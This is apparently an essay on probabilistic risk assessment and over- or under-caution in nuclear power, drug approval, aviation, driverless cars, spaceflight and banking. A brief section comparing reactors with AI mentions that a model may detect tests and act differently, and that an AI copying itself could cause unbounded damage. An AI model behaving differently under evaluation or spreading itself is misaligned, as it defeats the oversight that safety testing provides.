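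Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether the system works. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each path. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains, the overall risk is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that end in core damage. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Engineers can therefore estimate how often a system will fail even if it has never failed, as long as they have records for its parts.

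Suppose the emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if a valve they share sticks. Each pump fails one time in 100, and the valve sticks one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that the cooling fails is about

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011

If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, this path leads to a meltdown about once in 900,000 years. The valve accounts for ten elevenths of the risk, so a backup valve would help far more than a third pump.

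The team added up all the paths and put the chance of a meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors it expected by about 1980. It expected most meltdowns to kill nobody, because the building would hold back much of the radioactivity. It put the yearly chance that any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people or more at one in a million, which the summary compared to the chance of a meteorite doing the same. The team thought its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

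### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound and recommended using it more. The panel could not tell whether the figure for meltdowns was too high or too low, but it was certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty.

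The errors biased the risk estimate in both directions. The team had not accounted for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which made reactors look more dangerous. It had also dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once, and this could make reactors look safer. In the two-pump example, suppose that one in ten pump failures has a cause, such as a flood, that stops both pumps. The chance of losing both then rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,000, and the chance that the cooling fails nearly doubles.

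Lewis and colleagues criticized the summary most harshly, the only part most people read. Its main charts showed deaths soon after an accident but not later cancers, although the study's team had estimated that a one-in-a-million accident could cause 170 cancer deaths a year for decades. In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the commission no longer endorsed the summary or considered the overall risk figure reliable. Staff could still use the study's probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

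### Three Mile Island

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained away. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but little radioactivity escaped.

WASH-1400 had not analysed this plant, but it had found that small coolant leaks and human error contributed substantially to the risk of a meltdown. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. While people argued about the total risk, the agency had neglected the more useful ranking of dangers. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's historian Thomas Wellock describes how the accident revived a method that had seemed finished. Engineers could use it to improve reactor safety once nobody expected it to prove that reactors were safe.

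The accident was weaker evidence about the total probability of a meltdown. American reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a meltdown that early was about 2 percent, which casts doubt on the estimate without ruling it out.

### How many meltdowns?

The world's power reactors have now operated for more than 20,000 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's rate, that should have produced about one meltdown. The actual number depends on who is counting:

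| What counts | Number | Approximate reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many at WASH-1400's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melted reactors worldwide (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three at Fukushima) | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Accidents worldwide, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |

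The 0.4 percent figure is calculated as if the three Fukushima reactor accidents were independent, although one tsunami disabled all three reactors. An estimate of how often accidents happen should count Fukushima once. But a typical risk assessment analyses one reactor at a time, so its per-reactor figure should also include the risk from floods that reach neighbouring reactors.

A defender of WASH-1400 could leave out Chernobyl, since the study covered only American designs cooled by water. A critic could add older reactors in which some fuel melted, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and two at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. That would bring the total to eight melted reactors, or one in 2,500 reactor-years. The historical average may overstate today's risk, because operators made changes after each accident. On the other hand, the Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised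 plant risk studies for assuming that ageing does no damage, that pressure vessels never fail and that workers make fewer mistakes than they do.

The record suggests that the estimate was probably too low, though perhaps by no more than the factor of five that Rasmussen's team allowed for. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded instead that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. If so, a meltdown should happen once in 240,000 reactor-years, and the chance of even one in the United States so far would have been about 2 percent. The comparison also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, which is more consistent with the record.

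### The evacuation of Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. About 160,000 people left their homes. The United Nations committee on radiation has found no harm to residents' health that it can attribute directly to radiation. But officials have classed more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture as "disaster-related", meaning the people died from causes such as exhaustion or interrupted medical care.

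Local panels certify these deaths when they decide on compensation. Some of the people would have died anyway or had fled the tsunami, so the figure is an imprecise count of deaths from the nuclear evacuation. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues measured the effect more directly in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2013). They compared death rates before and after the evacuation of 328 residents from five nursing homes and found a 2.7-fold increase. The main objection is that the residents had also lived through an earthquake and shortages of staff and supplies. The increase differed greatly between homes, and one had no increase at all, which suggests that much of the harm came from how the residents were moved.

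There was a case for evacuating people early, because nobody knew in the first days how much radioactivity would escape, and waiting to find out might have exposed many people to it. The case was much weaker for evacuating frail patients within hours, without doctors or a destination, and for keeping people away for years from places where the radiation was low.

### What the shutdowns cost

Japan stopped all its reactors after the Fukushima accident and burned more imported fuel instead, which raised the price of electricity. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, compared regions where prices rose by different amounts to estimate the effect on deaths. People who faced higher prices used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimated that the higher prices caused at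 least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population.

The effect of electricity prices is hard to separate from everything else that changed in 2011. The government also urged people to save electricity, and fuel prices and the value of the yen affected bills. Regulators had just learned that their standards had failed, so the shutdown was not simply a result of fear.

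Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the rest by 2023. For *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant data to predict how each plant would have run without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In 2019 they estimated that air pollution from the extra coal killed about 1,100 people a year and that the phase-out's total cost was $12 billion a year. In the version they published in 2022, they estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

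These costs depend on how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes and on what Germany would otherwise have built. Germany had decided to leave nuclear power about a decade before the accident, and the government had extended the reactors' lives only in 2010, so the accident revived an old policy.

Even so, the closures are hard to justify by the risk of accidents. At the worldwide rate of one meltdown in 4,000 reactor-years, eight reactors have a 0.2 percent chance of one each year. If a meltdown would cost €200 billion, closing them avoids an expected loss of €400 million a year, much less than the lowest estimate of what the closures cost, €3 billion a year. A meltdown would have to cost €1.5 trillion for the closures to break even at that estimate. Someone strongly averse to disasters could still favour closure, but would have to accept continuing deaths from coal.

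Too little caution was also expensive. In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, which operated the Fukushima plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far higher than the plant was built to withstand. The company did not act on the figure in time to protect it from the 2011 tsunami. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated the cost of compensation, decontamination and waste storage at 13.5 trillion yen (about $120 billion), excluding work on the plant itself.

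### Goals in numbers

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals that defined how much risk is acceptable, a question Rasmussen's team had left to society. A plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death for people living within about a mile, or to the risk of dying of cancer for people within ten miles. Americans had a yearly chance of about 5 in 10,000 of dying in an accident, so the first limit works out to about 5 in 10 million a year.

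Deaths are hard to calculate, so the staff also use a proxy, which limits the chance of core damage to one in 10,000 per reactor-year. American plants generally meet this limit in their own risk assessments, but the worldwide historical rate of one in 4,000 exceeds it.

The goals leave out much of the harm an accident can do. Neither counts lost homes, contaminated land or deaths from an evacuation. No resident of Fukushima died from radiation soon after the accident there, so a measure based on such deaths captures almost none of the harm it did.

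### Risk-based and risk-informed

The NRC calls a decision "risk-based" if it depends only on the result of a risk assessment, and "risk-informed" if officials weigh that result alongside other considerations. It describes its own approach as risk-informed and combines probabilities with engineering judgement.

Suppose a company wants to test a pump every six months instead of every three, and calculates that this would raise the chance of core damage from 30 to 30.5 in a million per year. NRC guidance treats an increase of less than one in a million as very small, so a risk-based regulator would approve the change. A risk-informed regulator would also ask whether enough independent barriers remained, whether the safety margins were adequate and how the company would notice if the pump got worse.

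These additional checks protect against mistakes in the calculation. If the analysts have overlooked a way for the pump to fail, a second barrier may still prevent an accident. But with these checks, a company cannot be sure what the officials will decide, and overcautious officials can always ask for more.

### The 2025 executive order

In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), that directed the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months. In it, he blamed the agency for ignoring the "severe domestic and geopolitical costs" of its risk aversion. As evidence, he contrasted the 133 completed reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the two approved since then that had entered operation.

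The order combines the three explanations for excessive caution that Anna, Ben and Clara illustrate. It accuses the NRC of valuing safety too highly, using radiation models without a sound scientific basis, and charging hourly fees that reward slow reviews. The fall in reactor construction does not establish any of these accusations, because utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s as demand for electricity grew more slowly and building costs rose.

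The NRC must now decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on applications to extend old reactors' lives within a year. In October 2026 it allowed companies to support their applications with test data from reactors built for the Departments of Energy and War (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). A week later it set schedules that should finish most contested hearings in about a year (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). In November it announced a rule that limits its independent safety committee to new or especially important issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The NRC had proposed a much larger, 553-page overhaul of licensing in July (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*,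 2026).

### As low as reasonably achievable

The most disputed change concerns small doses of radiation. The NRC assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose, an assumption called the linear no-threshold model. For about 50 years it has therefore required companies and hospitals to respect dose limits and also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

The model is difficult to test at low doses. Suppose a million people each receive one millisievert, less than half of what people typically get from natural sources in a year. At the usual estimate of a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per 1,000 millisieverts, the model predicts 50 extra deaths. About 200,000 of these people will die of solid cancers anyway, and chance alone could easily move that number by several hundred, so researchers could not tell whether the 50 extra deaths had occurred.

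Larger studies of radiation workers have so far supported a proportional relationship between dose and risk for some cancers, even at low doses, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, and nobody has established a safe threshold. This evidence contradicts the order's claim that the model lacks a sound basis, although it doesn't prove the model right at the very lowest doses.

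In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA. It said that the methods behind its standards were sound but that people often applied them "without a reasonable stopping point". Companies spend very different amounts to avoid the same dose, and generally more than the NRC thinks the reduction is worth. This resembles Breyer's last 10 percent. It may also reflect Clara's problem, if managers overspend because they cannot predict what an inspector will accept. The NRC would replace ALARA with set actions that become stricter as doses approach the limits.

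The NRC estimated that the change would save the industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year. That is very little when one reactor can cost more than $10 billion, so ALARA is unlikely to explain why America stopped building reactors. However, the NRC did not quantify every benefit, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, expects developers of new, smaller reactors to gain the most (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*).

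Nieh also stressed that the dose limits would stay the same. But under the proposal, workers could exceed some annual limits if they stayed within limits for several years, and the NRC could allow case-by-case exceptions to the limits for the public. The change was still pending in late August, according to Brumfiel's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Energy Department had already dropped ALARA in January without a direct replacement.

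Critics answer that a limit was never meant to be a target. Pappas (2026) warns in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses. AIP reports that Representative Diana DeGette called the removal of ALARA "reckless". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that bypassing regulation endangers the industry itself (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2025). Fukushima supports his argument, because that one accident led Japan to shut down all its reactors. Critics also raise a legal objection. Trump said a 2024 law tells the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily, but Legal Planet's *Trump Goes Nuclear* (2025) points out that the passage concerns the agency's mission statement and requires it to keep following earlier safety policies.

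Both sides have a reasonable point about ALARA. A rule with a clear stopping point could prevent waste without much additional harm, but only if doses stay about where they are now. The NRC expects them to, and could check by publishing workers' doses before and after the change.

### How reactors differ from AI

Rasmussen's team could build a fault tree because engineers understand a reactor's parts, which fail in similar ways at many plants. Nobody can yet divide an AI model into parts, look up how often each one fails and combine the results. An AI model may also detect a test and behave differently during it, whereas a pump's failure rate does not depend on whether it is being inspected.

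A reactor holds a known amount of radioactive material in one place and cannot explode like an atomic bomb. Engineers can therefore put rough limits on the damage, though these limits have proved unreliable. The largest property loss estimated in WASH-1400 was $14 billion, or about $60 billion in 2016 dollars, roughly half the expected cost of compensation and clean-up at Fukushima. An AI system that can copy itself or act through other computers has no such physical limit on the damage it could do.

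Reactors also change slowly. Many run for 40 years or more, so their operators can learn from thousands of small faults, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. Even after 20,000 reactor-years of operation, experts' estimates of the meltdown rate still differ by a factor of two or three, depending on what they count. A similarly simple figure for an AI catastrophe would deserve much less confidence.

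For cases with too little data, Lewis and colleagues recommended using the trees to work out how an accident could unfold, and stating the limits of knowledge without pressure to put a number on what nobody can quantify. An AI developer could follow that advice now by looking for a single failure that would disable several safeguards, like the failure of the valve shared by two pumps.

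## Evidence from medicines, transport, spaceflight and banking

Reactor meltdowns are so rare that engineers still dispute 1970s estimates of their probability. Drug trials, airline flights and trading days produce results much faster, so errors in a risk estimate should be found sooner. People in these fields have followed numerical limits for decades and have still been both too cautious and too bold.

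### Two ways to be wrong about a drug

A drug regulator can approve a bad drug or reject a good one. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in many countries in the late 1950s, caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve it at the time because a reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of its safety.

*A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the free-market think tank FEE, argues that the FDA has a reason to delay drugs because the deaths of people waiting for a good one go unnoticed, in "an invisible graveyard". If so, FDA officials are in the same position as Clara, who is blamed only for bets that lose.

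The FDA uses a numerical limit to reduce the risk of approving ineffective drugs. A typical trial compares a new drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. A useless drug will sometimes look effective by luck, and the usual standard allows this in at most 2.5 percent of trials of useless drugs. Lowering the limit keeps out more useless drugs, but in a trial of the same size it also keeps out more effective ones.

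Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, looked for the limit that would do the least harm. They scored harm from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Taking a useless drug scores 0.07, their estimate of the average burden of side effects from medical treatment. Missing an effective drug scores the same as the disease itself, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

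Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs that work and 1,000 that don't. Each trial has 1,027 patients per group, the size Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend for pancreatic cancer. Multiplying the mistakes by their scores gives the total harm:

| | Limit of 27.9% | Limit of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs approved | 279 | 25 |
| Effective drugs rejected | 12 | 191 |
| Harm if the disease is pancreatic cancer | 28 | 138 |
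| Harm if the disease is prostate cancer | 20 | 11 |

The usual limit does about five times as much harm as the lenient one for pancreatic cancer, but about half as much for prostate cancer. When Montazerhodjat and Lo also let the size of the trial vary and counted the harm done during it, the best limit was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent and 1.2 to 1.5 percent.

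A regulator with a single limit can therefore be too strict in some cases and too lax in others. Of the 25 deadly diseases in the 2015 analysis, the usual limit was too strict for 20 and too lax for five. The five include diabetes and chronic lung disease, which are among the most common. FEE's commentary cites the analysis as evidence that the FDA is far too conservative, which is right for most of the diseases but not for those five.

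Fear does not explain this pattern well. A frightened agency might demand more proof for every drug, but it would not set too low a standard of proof for diabetes drugs. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the usual statistical limits to other industries, particularly manufacturing, where inspectors used them to decide whether to reject a batch of goods. The FDA has programmes that speed up drugs for serious diseases, but its published descriptions of them do not mention a different limit.

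The best limit depends heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs work. If only 200 of the 2,000 drugs worked, the total harm for pancreatic cancer would be 37 with the lenient limit and 30 with the usual one, so the usual limit would be better. The analysis also gives every drug the same score for side effects, although some cancer drugs are much more toxic than others. Its percentages are therefore less reliable than its main finding, that the limit should depend on how severe the disease is.

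In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which let companies combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. The blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes with disappointment that the first approach to trial design proposed in the guidance still starts from the usual error rate.

AI regulators could make the same mistake by setting one error limit for every product. A 5 percent error rate might be tolerable in a tool that suggests diagnoses to doctors in a region with no specialists, but far too high in one that adjusts insulin doses without supervision.

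### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators set stricter probability limits for more severe failures. An airliner's manufacturer has to show that any catastrophic failure, such as the loss of all flight controls, is no more likely than about one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is one in 10 million for a "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few people, and one in 100,000 for a "major" one, which mainly adds to the crew's workload.

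Regulators derived the strictest limit from the accident record. Airliners once had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so they limited each to one in a billion flight hours.

Nobody can test an aircraft for long enough to confirm such a figure. By the 3/*n* rule, the test would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years. Engineers therefore calculate the chance of failure from the failure rates of the parts, much as nuclear engineers do. Regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. This protects passengers if the calculation is wrong.

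The limit works only if someone classifies the failure correctly. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could trigger it wrongly. Boeing classed a wrong activation in normal flight as major, which made the limit 10,000 times looser than for a catastrophic failure. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it.

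Boeing had evidence against this assumption. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft. A strict limit was in force, but it did not apply to MCAS because of a doubtful judgement about how pilots would respond.

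### Fifteen more crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. It then estimated the risk of further accidents using its standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM).

The FAA's analysis, dated 3 December 2018, assumed that 4,800 of these aircraft would eventually be in service and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly if the software activated wrongly. It projected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. An FAA review board saw the results on 11 December. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. Boeing delivered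 nearly 150 more before a second one crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The projection of 15 crashes assumed that nobody would repair the fleet for decades, so it does not show that the FAA knowingly accepted that many. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, said the analysis was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing had to fix the software. The relevant risk was therefore the risk of a crash until July.

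A rough calculation shows how small that risk looked. Suppose each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years. The projection then means one crash in about 9,400 aircraft-years. With 350 aircraft in service, the expected number of crashes over eight months is

350 × (8 / 12) / 9,400 ≈ 0.025

That is a chance of about one in 40, or an average of 4.7 deaths. At the $10 million that American agencies spend to prevent a death, the expected loss is $47 million. If replacing each grounded aircraft cost $400,000 a month, keeping them all grounded until July would have cost $1.1 billion. By these figures, a risk-neutral official would have let them fly.

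If one crew in four would fail instead of one in 100, the expected loss would be 25 times as large, about $1.2 billion, and grounding the fleet would be worth its cost. The decision depended on how often pilots would fail, and the FAA had very little data on that. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian about a different analysis in which he had to estimate the same kind of probability. The pilots he asked gave very different answers, and he settled on one in 100. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

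The accident record should also have raised doubts. The fleet had flown at most about 350 aircraft-years before the Lion Air crash, so at the projected rate the FAA should have expected no more than 0.04 crashes by then, but there had been one. The FAA could fairly reply that its estimate assumed pilots had read the directive, which the Lion Air crew never saw. But that means the estimate depended on the directive working, which nobody had tested.

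The number was wrong, and the FAA also used it badly. A range for the pilots' failure rate would have shown that the analysis could support either grounding the aircraft or letting it keep flying. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told investigators that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. No fixed rule required the FAA to ground an aircraft above a certain risk. The FAA's draft *TARAM Handbook*, published for comment in March 2025, still describes its limits as guidelines that "are not risk thresholds that limit or compel safety action".

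The draft does include a stricter guideline for cases like this one. While a manufacturer works on a fix, the expected number of deaths should normally be no more than three, or one if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident. The rough estimate of 4.7 deaths exceeds both limits. If this guideline had been binding in 2018, the FAA would have had to require a faster fix or ground the aircraft, even using its optimistic figure for the pilots.

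Other regulators acted without a calculation. China grounded its 737 MAX aircraft the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed a day later, largely because the two accidents looked alike. The FAA said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded them on 13 March. Grounding the aircraft because of the resemblance turned out to be right, though two similar crashes could have had unrelated causes.

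Investigators mostly recommended better numbers. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had followed its own process but lacked data on how pilots react in emergencies, according to HSToday's summary of the review. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) recommended stating the uncertainty of each estimate, measuring crew performance, and ensuring that important results reach the administrator. The FAA had only one recognised expert in the method.

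### How good a driverless car has to be

Regulators have to decide how safe driverless cars must be before people may use them. Human drivers are the obvious comparison, since about 40,000 people a year die on American roads. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, compares two policies. One allows automated cars on the road once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

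In RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios comparing early deployment with waiting until the vehicles are nearly perfect. Early deployment saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all the scenarios, and over 30 years in all of them. The difference over 30 years could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

Most of the gain from using automated cars early comes from the assumption that they improve faster when they are in use. Suppose there are 40,000 road deaths a year and automated cars would do a fifth of all driving. If they are 10 percent safer than people, they prevent 40,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 800 deaths a year. If they are 90 percent safer, they prevent 7,200. Waiting 15 years for the 90 percent safer car would mean 12,000 deaths that the first car could have prevented. If experience on the road would have produced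 the safer car after ten years instead of 15, the number of preventable deaths rises to 44,000.

Early release could also lead to more deaths. If governments reacted to a few shocking crashes by banning the cars for two years after they had become 90 percent safer, 14,400 more people would die, which is more than the 12,000 saved in the simpler case. Something similar happened to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permit, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the crash, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. Regulators therefore have to plan for public fear, even if it is exaggerated.

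The safety of these cars can be measured, unlike the chance of an AI catastrophe. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the crash records of Waymo's robotaxis and human drivers in the same cities. In 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. By September 2025, Waymo's published data covered 127 million miles and showed about 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes.

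Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo. The cars drove only in selected cities, mostly in good weather. Human drivers also fail to report many minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate the total. These problems could change the percentages, but they are unlikely to account for all of such a large difference. The figures do not apply to other companies' cars.

Death rates take longer to measure than injury rates. Human drivers are involved in about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would have to drive about 230 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was lower. Even then, the record would apply only to the software that drove those miles. Human drivers do not all acquire the same fault at once, but every car in a fleet may receive the same update overnight, so one bad update could cause many crashes before anyone noticed.

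Critics of excessive caution can use data to support their case on self-driving cars. If a city bans cars that injure 80 or 90 percent fewer people than human drivers do, its officials need a reason other than safety. Data can also support caution, since a company whose cars crash more often than human drivers do cannot dismiss its critics as fearful.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA had far fewer flights to learn from. On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on the programme's 25th mission, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought a flight was to end in disaster. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he reported answers ranging from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the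 higher estimates coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers.

Feynman pointed out that with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He thought the history of similar rockets was a better guide. Each shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets, and of about 2,900 earlier flights with such rockets, 121 had failed, or one in 24. Feynman allowed that a mature design might fail only once in 50 flights, or perhaps slightly less than once in 100 with special care.

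Decades later, NASA analysts led by Teri Hamlin used everything the agency had learned about the shuttle to recalculate the risk of its early flights:

| Source | Chance of losing the shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| Managers before 1986 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers before 1986 | 1 in 100 |
| Later analysis, first nine flights | 1 in 9 |
| Later analysis, next 16 flights | 1 in 10 |
| Later analysis, end of the programme | 1 in 90 |
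| Actual record | 2 in 135 |

By the later figures, the chance of completing the first 25 flights without a loss was (8/9)⁹ × (9/10)¹⁶, or 6 percent. The managers had been wrong by a factor of 10,000 and the engineers by a factor of ten. The analysts knew about problems that NASA discovered only after losing a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. Their figures imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, while NASA lost one. The chance of losing no more than one was about 25 percent, so the record is consistent with their figures.

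NASA had avoided calculating such probabilities for years. Trudy Bell and Karl Esch explained why in *The Space Shuttle: A Case of Subjective Engineering* (1989). In the early 1960s, engineers at General Electric put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely at less than 5 percent. NASA's administrator feared that the figure would do great damage if it became public, and the agency lost interest in numerical estimates. The figure was far too pessimistic, since six of the seven missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. But NASA abandoned the method instead of improving it, which left its managers free to believe the estimate of 1 in 100,000.

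The night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters. NASA officials challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The discussion had focused on flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both cold and warm weather. The link with cold is obvious once flights without seal damage are included. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones.

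Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analysed these data in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic seal failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, the temperature at launch, and about 2 percent at 60°F. The calculation used only data that existed before the launch, so it would have supported the people who were afraid if someone had made it the night before.

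The engineers also faced an unusual burden of proof. Normally a contractor has to show that a launch is safe, but NASA's questions that night made them feel they had to prove it was unsafe. They couldn't do so because there had been no earlier launch anywhere near 31°F. An AI developer's safety staff could be in a similar position if they have to prove that a new model will cause harm before anyone will delay its release.

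### The limit that missed the worst days

Banks get far more feedback than NASA, because they find out every day how much they have gained or lost. In the 1990s many began to measure their risk with a figure called value at risk. A one-day 99 percent value at risk of $10 million means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on at most one day in 100. In 1996 an international committee of bank supervisors in Basel decided to let large banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate how much capital they needed to cover trading losses.

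The measure has a blind spot. Consider two portfolios over 1,000 trading days:

| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a loss of $10 million | 25 | 20 |
| Days with a loss of $500 million | 0 | 5 |
| Days with no loss | 975 | 975 |
| Value at risk (99 percent) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Average loss on the worst 25 days | $10 million | $108 million |

Both portfolios have the same value at risk, because portfolio B loses more than $10 million on only five days in 1,000. It would stay the same even if B lost $5 billion on those days. A trader who must keep value at risk below a limit therefore has a reason to prefer B if it earns slightly more on ordinary days. A typical way to build a portfolio like B is to sell insurance against rare disasters, which brings in steady premiums until a disaster happens.

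The Swiss bank UBS reported in *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* (2008) that its traders had held billions of dollars of the apparently safest slices of American mortgage securities. They bought protection against the first few percent of losses, which past price movements suggested would be enough. The bank's risk system treated the positions as fully hedged and counted their value at risk as zero, so they used none of the traders' limits. UBS wrote off more than $18 billion in 2007, mostly on investments linked to American mortgages.

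The models also relied on recent history. House prices had been rising and markets had been calm, so the calculated risk was low and banks could hold larger positions with the same capital. In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, said that the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. If daily losses followed a bell curve, even a five-standard-deviation loss would occur only about once in 14,000 years. The repeated losses meant that the model was wrong. Ord and his colleagues say that a risk report leaves out this possibility.

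In 2016 the Basel committee agreed to replace value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5 percent of days. In the example, these are the worst 25 days, so expected shortfall is $10 million for A and $108 million for B. When losses follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost identical, with expected shortfall at 2.34 standard deviations and value at risk at 2.33. The change therefore mainly affects banks whose worst days are much worse than a bell curve predicts. Several governments have since postponed the new rules.

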